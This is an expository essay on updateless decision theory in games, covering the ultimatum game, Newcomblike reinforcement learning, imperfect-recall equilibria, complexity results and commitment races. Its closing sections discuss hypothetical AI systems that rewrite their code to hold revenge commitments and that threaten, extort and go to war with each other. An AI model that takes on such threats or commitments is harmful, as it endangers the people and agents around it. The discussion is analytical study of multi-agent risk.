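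The reason is the same as for a single agent. With the other players' policies fixed, a player's *ex ante* payoff is a sum that it can maximise one observation at a time. For example, when the column driver goes straight, the row driver's best policy is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.25. She finds the same policy if she looks at her car first and then compares 1 with 0, or 2 with 1, depending on which car she has.

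This argument requires payoffs that depend only on the acts the players perform. It also requires perfect recall, because without it one observation can cover several decisions in the same run, as it does for the absent-minded driver. The argument does not apply to observations with probability zero. Their terms add nothing to the sum, so a policy can prescribe anything there and still be the best *ex ante*. Harsanyi noted this exception himself.

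The two kinds of equilibrium can also differ when there are uncountably many types, though they are equivalent with finitely or countably many, according to Hellman and Levy (2021) in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games*. The difference appears in approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. *Ex ante*, ε limits a player's average gain over all its types, so a few types may still be able to gain a lot. Hellman and Levy identify a class of games that always have approximate equilibria in the *ex ante* sense but may have none in the Bayesian sense.

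Harsanyi used the *ex ante* form with some reluctance because it seems to imply that a player exists for a while without knowing its own type and chooses a strategy during that time, which he called an unrealistic assumption. His sequel gives an example of a cooperative game that the normal form represents badly. He attributed this to the normal form's assumption of "immediate commitment", since the players in a Bayesian game commit themselves only later. Immediate commitment is the right description for updateless agents, because they choose as if they had once not known their type, even though they may always have known it.

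Reinhard Selten suggested a version to Harsanyi that avoids the unrealistic assumption. It replaces each player with several, one for each possible type, and each of them chooses only its own strategy. A lottery then picks which of them play, and the rest get nothing. For an ordinary Bayesian game this makes no real difference. But in counterfactual mugging, it turns the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails into separate players, which removes the connection between observations that makes the updateless agent pay. The tails player refuses because it would lose $100 by paying, and the $10,000 would go to the heads player.

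### Observations that never occur

In games, the players' own policies determine which observations have probability zero, and the ultimatum game shows how much can depend on those observations. A proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units, in whole units from 1 to 9. If the responder accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If it rejects, both get nothing.

The proposer observes nothing before it moves, so its deterministic policies are just the nine offers. The responder sees the offer and may accept or reject each one, which gives it 2⁹ = 512 policies. Here are three of each, with the proposer's payoff first:

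| | Accept anything | Reject less than 5 | Reject less than 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer 1** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Offer 9** | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 |

"Offer 9" and "reject less than 9" form a Nash equilibrium. The proposer gets 1, and any lower offer would earn it nothing. The responder gets 9, which is the most it can get from an offer of 9. "Offer 1" and "accept anything" form another equilibrium, because the responder gets 1 by accepting and would get 0 by rejecting. For every whole number k from 1 to 9, "offer k" and "reject less than k" form an equilibrium. All nine splits are Pareto optimal, since each distributes the full 10 units.

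Most game theorists would accept only one of these equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game after some of the moves, when everyone knows what those moves were. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as optimal behaviour "from any point in the game onward". After an offer of 8, the responder gets 8 by accepting and 0 by rejecting. The equilibrium with "Reject less than 9" is therefore not subgame perfect, even though the proposer never offers 8 in it. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts every offer, so the proposer offers 1.

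Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude equilibria that depend on behaviour of this kind in unreached parts of the game. He points out in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that the normal form doesn't show this behaviour, which he took as a reason to use a different representation of the game. But an updateless agent compares policies by their *ex ante* payoffs, which are the payoffs the normal form contains.

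An article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, therefore describes dropping subgame perfection as part of the idea of updateless decision theory. In its example, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only adds to her loss. But if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, she rarely has to act on hers, and the policy leaves her better off overall.

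This reasoning assumes that Bob behaves differently towards people who have Alice's policy, which the definition of Nash equilibrium does not guarantee. If his behaviour is fixed, the threat gains her nothing. Likewise, in the ultimatum game, "reject less than 9" and "accept anything" both earn the responder 9 against a fixed offer of 9. If the responder's prior assigns any probability to a lower offer, and its policy has no influence on the offer, then "accept anything" is strictly better even *ex ante*, so updatelessness alone gives the responder no reason to reject.

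Suppose instead that the proposer tries to predict the responder's policy. It offers 1 to a responder that accepts anything. If the responder's policy is to reject less than 9, the proposer recognises this with probability q and offers 9, and otherwise offers 1. The responder now gets 1 by accepting anything and 9q on average by rejecting less than 9, so rejecting is the better policy if q is greater than 1/9.

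Arbital's encyclopedia article *Ultimatum Game* considers players who can predict each other fully. An updateless responder looks for a policy that provably earns it 10, finds none, and then proves that "reject less than 9" earns it 9 from an updating proposer. The proposer simulates the responder's answer to every offer, finds that it accepts only 9, and offers 9. If the responder is the updating player, it accepts any amount it can get, so an updateless proposer offers it 1.

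The outcome is much less clear if both players are updateless, because each wants the other to adapt. If the proposer aims at the equilibrium where it offers 1, and the responder aims at the equilibrium where it gets 9, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium, because given the other's policy, the proposer would rather have offered 9 and the responder would rather have accepted 1. But if both had switched, the proposer would have offered 9 to a responder willing to take 1, which is not an equilibrium either.

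Arbital reports that nobody has derived a formal solution for two such players, although Eliezer Yudkowsky has informally proposed a rejection rule that deters greedy offers. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* concluded more generally that no strategy is best against every opponent when a game has several equilibria and the players may aim at different ones.

Human responders do reject low offers. In one set of results that Arbital cites, they accepted 96% of offers of $5 out of $10, but only 45% of offers of $3 and 20% of offers of $1. A proposer facing these people earns $4.80 on average by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1. The subgame-perfect offer of $1 earns the least on average of the five offers that the article lists, because the responders' policies are not subgame perfect.

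### Payoffs that depend on the policy itself

In the ultimatum game, a player's policy for offers that are never made can affect the outcome, but each player's payoff still depends only on the offer made and the answer given. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff also depends on the policy itself, because Omega responds to it.

In the general case, the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with self-driving cars. A company could test careful and aggressive driving by choosing a style at random each morning. Other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using, so they would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might perform better. If the company then put thousands of careful cars on the road, people would learn that these cars rarely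 take risks and start cutting in front of them. The test would miss this effect of the policy because it measured only the effect of careful acts.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the act. In a Newcomblike process they may also depend on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows these probabilities but not how the agent's own randomising will turn out. Let p be the probability of taking one box. For an agent with that policy:

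- taking one box has an expected reward of 10p
- taking both boxes has an expected reward of 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole has an expected reward of p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the policy's value rises with p, so the best policy is to always take one box.

A policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes is a best act for an agent with that policy. (Bell and colleagues call this "strongly ratifiable", because they also use a weaker condition.) The test compares single acts while the policy stays fixed, along with everything that responds to it. Ratifiability and optimality may or may not agree:

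| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, worth 10 | Both boxes, worth 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time, worth 5 | Each city half the time, worth 5 |
| Coordination game against a copy | Always A, worth 2 | Always A, worth 2; always B, worth 1; A one third of the time, worth 2/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Always cooperate, worth 3 | Always defect, worth 1 |

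In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. The agent gets 0 if they meet and 10 otherwise. If the agent favours one city, the other is safer, so only an even mixture is ratifiable. In the coordination game, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy π is ratifiable if and only if (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium. Both conditions require that a player cannot gain by changing its own act while the other player's policy stays fixed. The best policy against a copy can fail this requirement, as cooperating in both roles did for the cloned guard and inmate.

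Agents that learn the value of each act separately run into the same problem. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, so it can never settle on taking one box in their version of Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, an agent that always takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional experiments, never settles at all, because it never chooses between the acts with equal probability. An agent that evaluates whole policies avoids this limitation. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value, and it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

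A Newcomblike process differs from a game because its environment can react to the agent's policy in any way, whereas other players in a game respond in ways that serve their own goals. Bell and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage when the others are people, who often reason badly about small risks of large harm, such as car crashes. But the model contains only one agent who chooses. With two updateless agents, each is part of the environment that reacts to the other, so neither can take the other's reaction as given.

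### What stays fixed when an agent imagines another policy?

To compare its policy with an alternative, a player must assume something about what policies the others would have if it switched. Nash's definition assumes that their policies would stay the same. This suits what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls "decoupled" agents, each of which decides independently of the others' decisions in the same round. Decisions are not independent in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, or when the proposer predicts the responder.

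One alternative is to treat the policies as correlated, so that choosing a policy is evidence about what similar agents choose. The correlation need not be perfect. Cooper and colleagues describe it with a dependence function F: an agent that cooperates with probability p expects its counterpart to cooperate with probability F(p). In their example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must choose twice, with a drug that stops her from remembering the first choice. Theodora's side counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone), Dorothea's expected utility is

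3F² + 2(1 − p).

If F is a fixed number, she does best by always defecting. But suppose she believes that F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, which rises from 1/6 if she always defects to 5/6 if she always cooperates. Her best policy is then to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for always cooperating or always defecting. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so her best policy changes only because she makes a different assumption about Theodora.

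The other players may also react to the policy because they can find out what it is, for instance by reading an agent's code. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study a mild form of this, in which each player believes that the others might detect a change in its strategy. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty c. A firm that plans to sue thinks its plan will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will then sue too. If the other firm would otherwise cooperate, suing is worth r − εc and cooperating is worth 0. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of a leak, suing is worth −1, so both firms cooperate.

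Halpern and Pass's condition for a rational choice differs from the usual one in a single place. A player normally compares its strategy σ with an alternative σ′ against the same beliefs μ about the others:

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ).

A translucent player compares

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ′),

where μ′ is what it believes the others would do if it switched to σ′. If μ′ is always the same as μ, this is the ordinary condition.

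If μ′ can be anything, very few strategies are irrational. Halpern and Pass show that common belief in rationality, including the belief that the others would stay rational if one switched strategies, then excludes a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. One repeats the test after removing the strategies that fail. In the 10-unit ultimatum game, this rules out only one of the responder's 512 policies, rejecting every offer, and none of the proposer's. A theory of how updateless agents play therefore needs an account of which beliefs about the others' reactions are reasonable. An agent that chooses from its prior must have those beliefs before it has observed the other players.

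## Does the game always have a Nash equilibrium?

Suppose each updateless agent holds the others' policies fixed when it compares its own, as Nash's definition requires. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. An agent with finitely many possible observations and acts has finitely many deterministic policies, like the responder's 512 in the ultimatum game. The theorem therefore covers a policy-selection game among such agents if each can draw one whole policy at random and then follow it. The agents don't need to share a prior, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the players' payoffs relate to each other. The theorem also applies to games with predictors, as long as they respond to the policy an agent has drawn and not to the probabilities of the draw.

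It doesn't cover agents whose instances have to randomise separately, and some games among such agents have no equilibrium at all.

### One draw or several

Suppose an agent draws policy A with probability t and policy B otherwise. With the other players' strategies fixed, its expected utility is

t · EU(A) + (1 − t) · EU(B),

which is linear in t. If A and B are both best responses, then so is every mixture of them. The set of best responses is therefore convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. Nash's proof needs this. It takes each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that counter it, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some combination counters itself. Without convexity there is no such guarantee, because the best response can jump from one strategy to another without passing through anything in between. (A similar argument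 shows that reflective oracles exist, which are idealised devices for agents that predict one another.)

An agent can also randomise separately at each decision, as the absent-minded driver does at each intersection. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy and reserve "mixed strategy" for randomising once over whole policies.

The difference between mixed and behavioural strategies doesn't matter for players with perfect recall. By Kuhn's theorem (1953), each mixed strategy of such a player has a behavioural counterpart that leads to every outcome with the same probability, and vice versa. A player who remembers its earlier acts can make its later ones depend on them, so it can reproduce any correlation that a single draw would create. A player with imperfect recall can't always do this. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*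 (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), its behavioural strategies then achieve only part of what its mixed strategies can, unless the player is absent-minded. The absent-minded driver is an exception because he does better by randomising at each intersection than by a single draw between "always exit" and "always continue".

An updateless agent has imperfect recall if several of its instances act in the same run of events without knowing what the others have seen or done. Copies in separate rooms are one example. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another, in which people test an AI agent in simulation and the agent must later act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test.

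### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

Tewolde and colleagues also describe a small game that has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle, and again just before she kicks. By then she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. Her payoffs are as follows, and the keeper's are the same numbers with the opposite sign:

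| Kicker's two choices | Keeper jumps left | Keeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 3 | −1 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

Let a be the probability that she first chooses left, b the probability that she chooses left the second time, and q the probability that the keeper jumps left. Since she randomises separately, her choices are both left with probability ab and both right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Her expected payoff is

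U = 4[ab(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − b)q] − 1.

No values of a, b and q form an equilibrium:

- If q is less than ½, her only best response is left both times, but the keeper would then rather always jump left.
- If q is more than ½, her only best response is right both times, but the keeper would then rather always jump right.
- If q is exactly ½, she has two best responses, left both times and right both times, because anything else risks a mismatch. Against either of them, the keeper would rather always jump to the side she has picked.

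In the last case, her set of best responses is not convex. If q = ½ and she chooses left with the same probability p each time, her expected payoff is (2p − 1)². This is 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, which are both best responses, but 0 at p = ½, the worst choice of p.

Once her strategy is fixed, the keeper's best reply leaves her with four times the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b), minus 1. The product of those two numbers is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most ¼. The most she can guarantee herself is therefore 0, which she achieves by tossing a separate fair coin for each choice.

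Now she has a single coin, which she tosses before the game and can look at both times. She goes left twice after heads and right twice after tails. Her choices always agree, and the keeper, who can't see the coin, guesses wrong half the time. She gets ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1 on average, whatever he does. If he also jumps left half the time, neither can gain by switching, so with the coin, the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

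Without the shared coin, the keeper can limit her payoff to 1, but she can guarantee herself only 0. This difference is the duality gap, and a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if the gap is zero. A gap of 1 also rules out approximate equilibria. Whatever they do, her best response would bring her payoff to at least 1, and his would bring it to at most 0. Their possible gains add up to at least 1, so one of them can always gain ½ or more.

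### A shared and secret seed

Whether updateless agents are assured of an equilibrium can thus depend on whether they can fix a random seed in advance and keep it from their opponents. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies aside because the shared coin would imply a form of memory. That makes sense in a model of forgetting, but the kicker needs only one bit of memory, and it doesn't have to record anything she did. A designer could write a random number into a program before copying it, and every copy could use the number to pick the same policy. Nash's theorem would then apply again. (It promises an absent-minded agent a little less, since such an agent might still gain by randomising separately, as the driver does.)

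The seed must also be secret. If the keeper can see the kicker's coin, then after each toss the two of them face the original shoot-out, which has no equilibrium.

A signalling game from Carminati and colleagues shows how much secrecy helps when one instance has information to pass to another. One member of a team sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit. A teammate and an opponent then each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the team members randomise separately, they can guarantee only −½, because the opponent learns as much from the announcement as the teammate does. If they share a secret coin flip, they can guarantee 0. The first member announces the true bit after heads and the opposite bit after tails, so the teammate can always decode the message but the opponent learns nothing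 from it.

Such a seed is hard to keep when the opponent simulates the agent. If the simulated copy has the same seed as the real agent, the opponent can find out what the agent will do. If the copy has a different seed, the two randomise separately again. An updateless agent could therefore face a game without an equilibrium even though it can choose any policy.

### Games that have an equilibrium anyway

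A game with separate randomisation can still have an equilibrium. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) notes that one always exists if each player's expected utility is a concave function of that player's own probabilities. Concavity means that a strategy between two others is worth at least the corresponding weighted average of the two. Utility in the shoot-out isn't concave, because an in-between strategy can be worth less than that average.

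*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a different condition for an equilibrium to exist. If the game with the players' lost memories restored has an equilibrium in which their behavior doesn't depend on those memories, it is also an equilibrium of the original game. The kicker's game doesn't meet this condition because she would use her restored memory to repeat her first choice.

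Restoring memory may create an equilibrium without making the players better off. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that, for any fraction, however small, there is a two-player game in which giving one player perfect recall cuts both players' payoffs to that fraction of what they were, or less.

### How hard are equilibria to find?

Knowing that an equilibrium exists is little help to an agent that can't compute one. The evidential and causal equilibria of a single agent, in which each instance is satisfied with its own choice, extend to games with several players. In the shoot-out, flipping a separate fair coin for every choice is an equilibrium in both of these weaker senses. The kicker can gain only by changing both of her choices together.

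Tewolde and colleagues (2023, 2024) worked out how hard these problems are, building partly on earlier results. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. "Approximately" here means to within a very small error.

| Problem | Difficulty | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One player: can any policy reach a given value, approximately? | NP-complete | Questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check |
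| One player: can any policy reach it exactly? | ∃ℝ-complete | Questions about whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities |
| One player: find an approximate evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete, if the number of acts per decision is bounded | Searches that improve a solution step by step until no step helps |
| One player: find an approximate causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Step-by-step searches over continuous quantities, such as gradient ascent |
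| Several players: find an approximate causal equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Searches for a fixed point, such as a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game |
| Several players: does a Nash equilibrium exist, approximately? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check with the help of a solver for NP problems |
| Several players: does an exact Nash equilibrium exist? | At least as hard as ∃ℝ, and within ∃∀ℝ | For ∃∀ℝ, questions about whether some real numbers satisfy polynomial conditions for all values of certain others |

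The single-player problem is hard even to solve approximately. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is still NP-complete to decide whether a given value is achievable or is more than 0.1 above the highest achievable value.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is so hard because the shoot-out can be combined with a difficult single-player puzzle for the kicker. In the combined game, the keeper chooses between leaving, which gives both players 0, and continuing, which leads at random to the puzzle or to the shoot-out. If he continues with any positive probability, the players may reach the shoot-out, so they can't be in equilibrium. An equilibrium exists only if leaving is best for him, which depends on whether the kicker can score at least 0 in the puzzle. A method for deciding whether the game has an equilibrium would therefore also determine whether the kicker can reach that score.

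Causal equilibria always exist, and finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. Evidential equilibria may not exist when there are several players. If the kicker can't tell her two decisions apart, she has to use the same p for both, and the shoot-out then has no evidential equilibrium either. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is therefore more suitable for agents with limited computing power. However, a causal equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for an agent than its best policy.

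A shared seed guarantees an equilibrium but doesn't make it easy to compute. Carminati and colleagues study two-player zero-sum games in which both players have imperfect recall but neither is absent-minded. Finding the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for behavioural strategies and Δ₂ᴾ-complete for mixed strategies. An efficient program with access to a solver for NP problems could handle the mixed case, which is probably easier than the behavioural one but still NP-hard.

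### Recent algorithms

Carminati and colleagues compute mixed equilibria by turning the game into one with perfect recall. In the new game, a coordinator plays for all of a player's instances by giving them instructions for every situation they might be in. This game can be exponentially larger than the original, but a compressed version often avoids much of the growth. The method works best when the instances have similar information. In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) find a new class of efficiently solvable single-player problems by reordering the actions in games without absent-mindedness.

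Regret matching gave the strongest results for causal equilibria in single-player problems in the 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. It plays each act with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, which measures how much more the agent would have earned with that act. One version matched the best value found by any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for gradient descent. There was little theory to explain why regret matching should work outside games of pure conflict, so *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) set out to develop some.

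Zheng and colleagues give an algorithm for checking whether a game has a Nash equilibrium. It picks a combination of behavioural strategies that passes the first-order test for an equilibrium, then computes each player's best response to it. If no player can gain by switching strategy, the combination is a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the algorithm adds a condition that rules out that combination without ruling out any equilibrium, and tries again. For almost all payoffs, it ends after finitely many rounds with either an equilibrium or a proof that none exists.

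Computing time rises steeply with the size of the game. In single-player tests with three acts per decision and utility polynomials of degree 4, the underlying method took about 0.02 seconds when the agent had to plan for two distinguishable situations and about 44 minutes when it had to plan for nine. In a direct comparison, gradient ascent was faster on the larger problems, but on some of them it found the best policy from only about 1% of its random starting points.

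## What happens when every player wants to commit first?

In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. An updateless driver can secure that equilibrium if her opponent predicts her policy and then best-responds to it. She adopts a policy of going straight because he then swerves and she gets 4. If her policy were to swerve, he would go straight and she would get 1.

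### The leader's advantage

She is in the position of the leader in a Stackelberg game, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a strategy s, and the follower learns what it is and plays a best response b(s). The leader therefore picks the s that maximises

u(s, b(s)).

If a leader can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium, because she could commit to her strategy from that equilibrium. In Chicken, suppose she goes straight with probability x. The other driver is willing to swerve once x reaches ½, and her expected payoff is then 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x, so her best commitment is to go straight every time.

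People usually need a device to commit themselves, such as a contract or, in a game of chicken, throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) credits Thomas Schelling with showing that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, and adds that this works only if the others believe the commitment. An updateless agent facing a good predictor needs no device, because it already acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting, and the predictor can see this. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this "costless commitment". The same ability protects the agent from bullies, since it can have a policy of never giving in to them.

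The leader is the player whose decision comes first in logical time, even if it comes later by the clock. One decision comes before another in logical time if the second player works out the first player's decision and then adapts to it. If only one player can simulate the other, the player being simulated is the leader. Less computing power can therefore be an advantage. In Chicken, a driver too simple to predict anyone goes straight, and a cleverer opponent foresees this and swerves.

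But being predictable can also hurt a player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player always loses if the opponent can predict her exact move. The kicker in the penalty shoot-out has the same problem if the keeper can predict which way she will shoot.

### Two leaders

Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Like the two updateless players in the ultimatum game, each wants the other to adapt. If each expects the other to do so, both go straight and get 0.

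In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski compares this to players who write their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Players who move at the same time always have to guess what the other will do, but an updating player can base its guess on experience with similar opponents, while an updateless agent has to guess from a prior that doesn't include that experience.

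Even if the drivers decide sensibly whether to lead, they may still crash, because both may commit to going straight. Suppose each can either commit or wait to see whether the other has committed. A driver who waits swerves if the other has committed. If both wait, suppose they play the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
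| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken. A driver does best to commit if the other waits and to wait if the other commits. If she thinks the other will wait with probability b, committing is worth 4b and waiting is worth 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b, so she should commit if b is more than 1/3. If both drivers start with b above 1/3, both will commit and are certain to crash.

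In the new game's mixed equilibrium, the option to commit early makes both drivers worse off. Each waits a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 4/3 instead of 2. They crash in 17 of every 36 meetings instead of 9, mostly because both have committed.

Demski thinks the trouble arises because an updateless agent wants to move first in every game, or at least to have the option. It wants to announce its commitments before anyone else can, so that the others have to adapt to them. But it also wants to learn how the others will react, without letting what it learns weaken its position. Two such agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

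The race also makes the decision harder. A driver in Chicken has 2 possible acts. There are 4 deterministic rules for responding to the other driver's act, 16 for responding to the other driver's choice among those 4 rules, and 65,536 for responding to a choice among those 16. Each step up gives the agent more ways to shape the other's behaviour. But for others to take its decision as given, the agent has to decide sooner and in a simpler, more predictable way. Demski concludes that two agents who choose policies early have the same coordination problem as two who choose acts late, but with more options and less time to think.

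### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that the danger extends well beyond updateless agents, to any agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care how its options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first among them can largely control what the others do, because each agent learns about the others while making its own choices and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

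On this account, going updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that expects to meet others therefore has a reason to do it early, before thinking much about game theory or what the others might do. The pressure is strongest when the others can predict its reasoning in detail, because it can't bluff and they will respond to whatever it decides.

In the simplest disaster, two drivers playing Chicken both throw out their steering wheels and crash. Kokotajlo also describes two artificial intelligences that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives, which is the same fraction of the most each player could get. When they meet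 years later, they end up at war.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 units of something, but Ben has no use for more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 each, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of their maximum, so Ann gets 6⅔ and Ben gets 3⅓. If Ann insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben on the Nash solution, they demand 11⅔ units between them. Each sees the other as a bully, although each demand is fair under a respectable theory of bargaining.

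One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee such an outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early pushes agents to act before they are wise enough to foresee it. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits from committing sooner.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. But changing a program's code can give it a lifelong commitment to revenge, which a person can't easily acquire. Programs may also be better able to convince others that they are committed, and retaliation or a bad reputation may harm them less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly notes that the ability to make binding commitments can help AI systems cooperate but also makes extortion and brinkmanship possible.

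Kokotajlo wasn't sure the problem was big. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

### Is it safer to wait?

An updateless agent can adopt a policy of waiting, thinking for longer and then choosing. An agent using UDT 2, Dai's later proposal, does roughly this. It treats policies as programs and decides for itself how long to think about them. But the agent has to use its early beliefs to judge whether waiting is a good idea. According to Demski, these beliefs would have to be at least good enough to reflect how poor they are. Logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after only a little thought.

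Waiting also has a drawback, because it lets other players influence the agent. A driver who finds out what the other is doing and then best-responds will never crash into a committed opponent. But anyone who knows this about her can make her swerve by committing to drive straight. If she ignores what the other driver does, nobody can influence her this way, but she may crash. She faces the same choice with every fact that might affect her decision. She can't always avoid it by refusing to look, since even thinking about the other driver's incentives gives her a rough prediction of his behaviour.

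If she learns everything first and decides afterwards which facts to use, other players can still influence that decision whenever it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't depend on what she has learned, she has really made the decision in advance.

Knowledge alone does an updateless agent no harm, so this isn't an argument for staying ignorant. But the agent has to decide from its prior which facts its acts will depend on, and agents with different priors may decide differently. If only one agent lets its demands depend on the other's threats, that agent gives way. If neither does, they may fight.

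Greater intelligence may not help agents coordinate much, because their opponents become more intelligent too. As a Go program improves, it wins more often against humans but not against copies of itself. Smarter agents would find more ways to reach agreements and also more ways to get a larger share. They would coordinate better only if the first ability grew faster than the second.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other player until it has made its own commitment. A note added a few days later describes a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The proposal might still stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster, but it no longer explains how they would avoid the race.

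Agents can also make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other players have committed to, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does too, mutual cooperation becomes stable. The players have to reveal their commitments to each other, for example by showing their code. Conditional commitments can still clash. The commitment that ruins Ann and Ben, to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, is conditional.

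### Crashing into a madman

A commenter on Demski's post argued that other agents can't exploit an updateless agent just because it thinks for longer. In a game of Chicken, an updateless driver should swerve if she meets a madman who goes straight no matter what. A sane driver who knows this might turn himself into a madman to make her swerve. But if her policy is to crash into anyone who went mad for that purpose, he gains nothing by doing so.

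The policy can be worthwhile even if she can't tell the two kinds of madman apart. Suppose a share m of drivers are mad by nature, and the rest predict her policy and become mad only if it pays. Suppose also that meeting a driver who stays sane is worth 2 to her. If she always swerves for madmen, everyone she meets is mad and she gets 1. If she always crashes into them, she gets 0 from natural madmen and 2 from everyone else, for an average of 2(1 − m). Crashing is the better policy if fewer than half of the drivers are mad by nature.

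She doesn't have to crash every time. If she goes straight against a madman with probability r, he gets 4(1 − r) on average. If r is more than ¼, that is less than the 3 each driver gets when both swerve.

The commenter then described an agent that was supposed to find, for each act a, the highest u for which it can prove "if I do a, my utility is at least u", and then pick the act with the highest guarantee. In Chicken, this agent swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will swerve.

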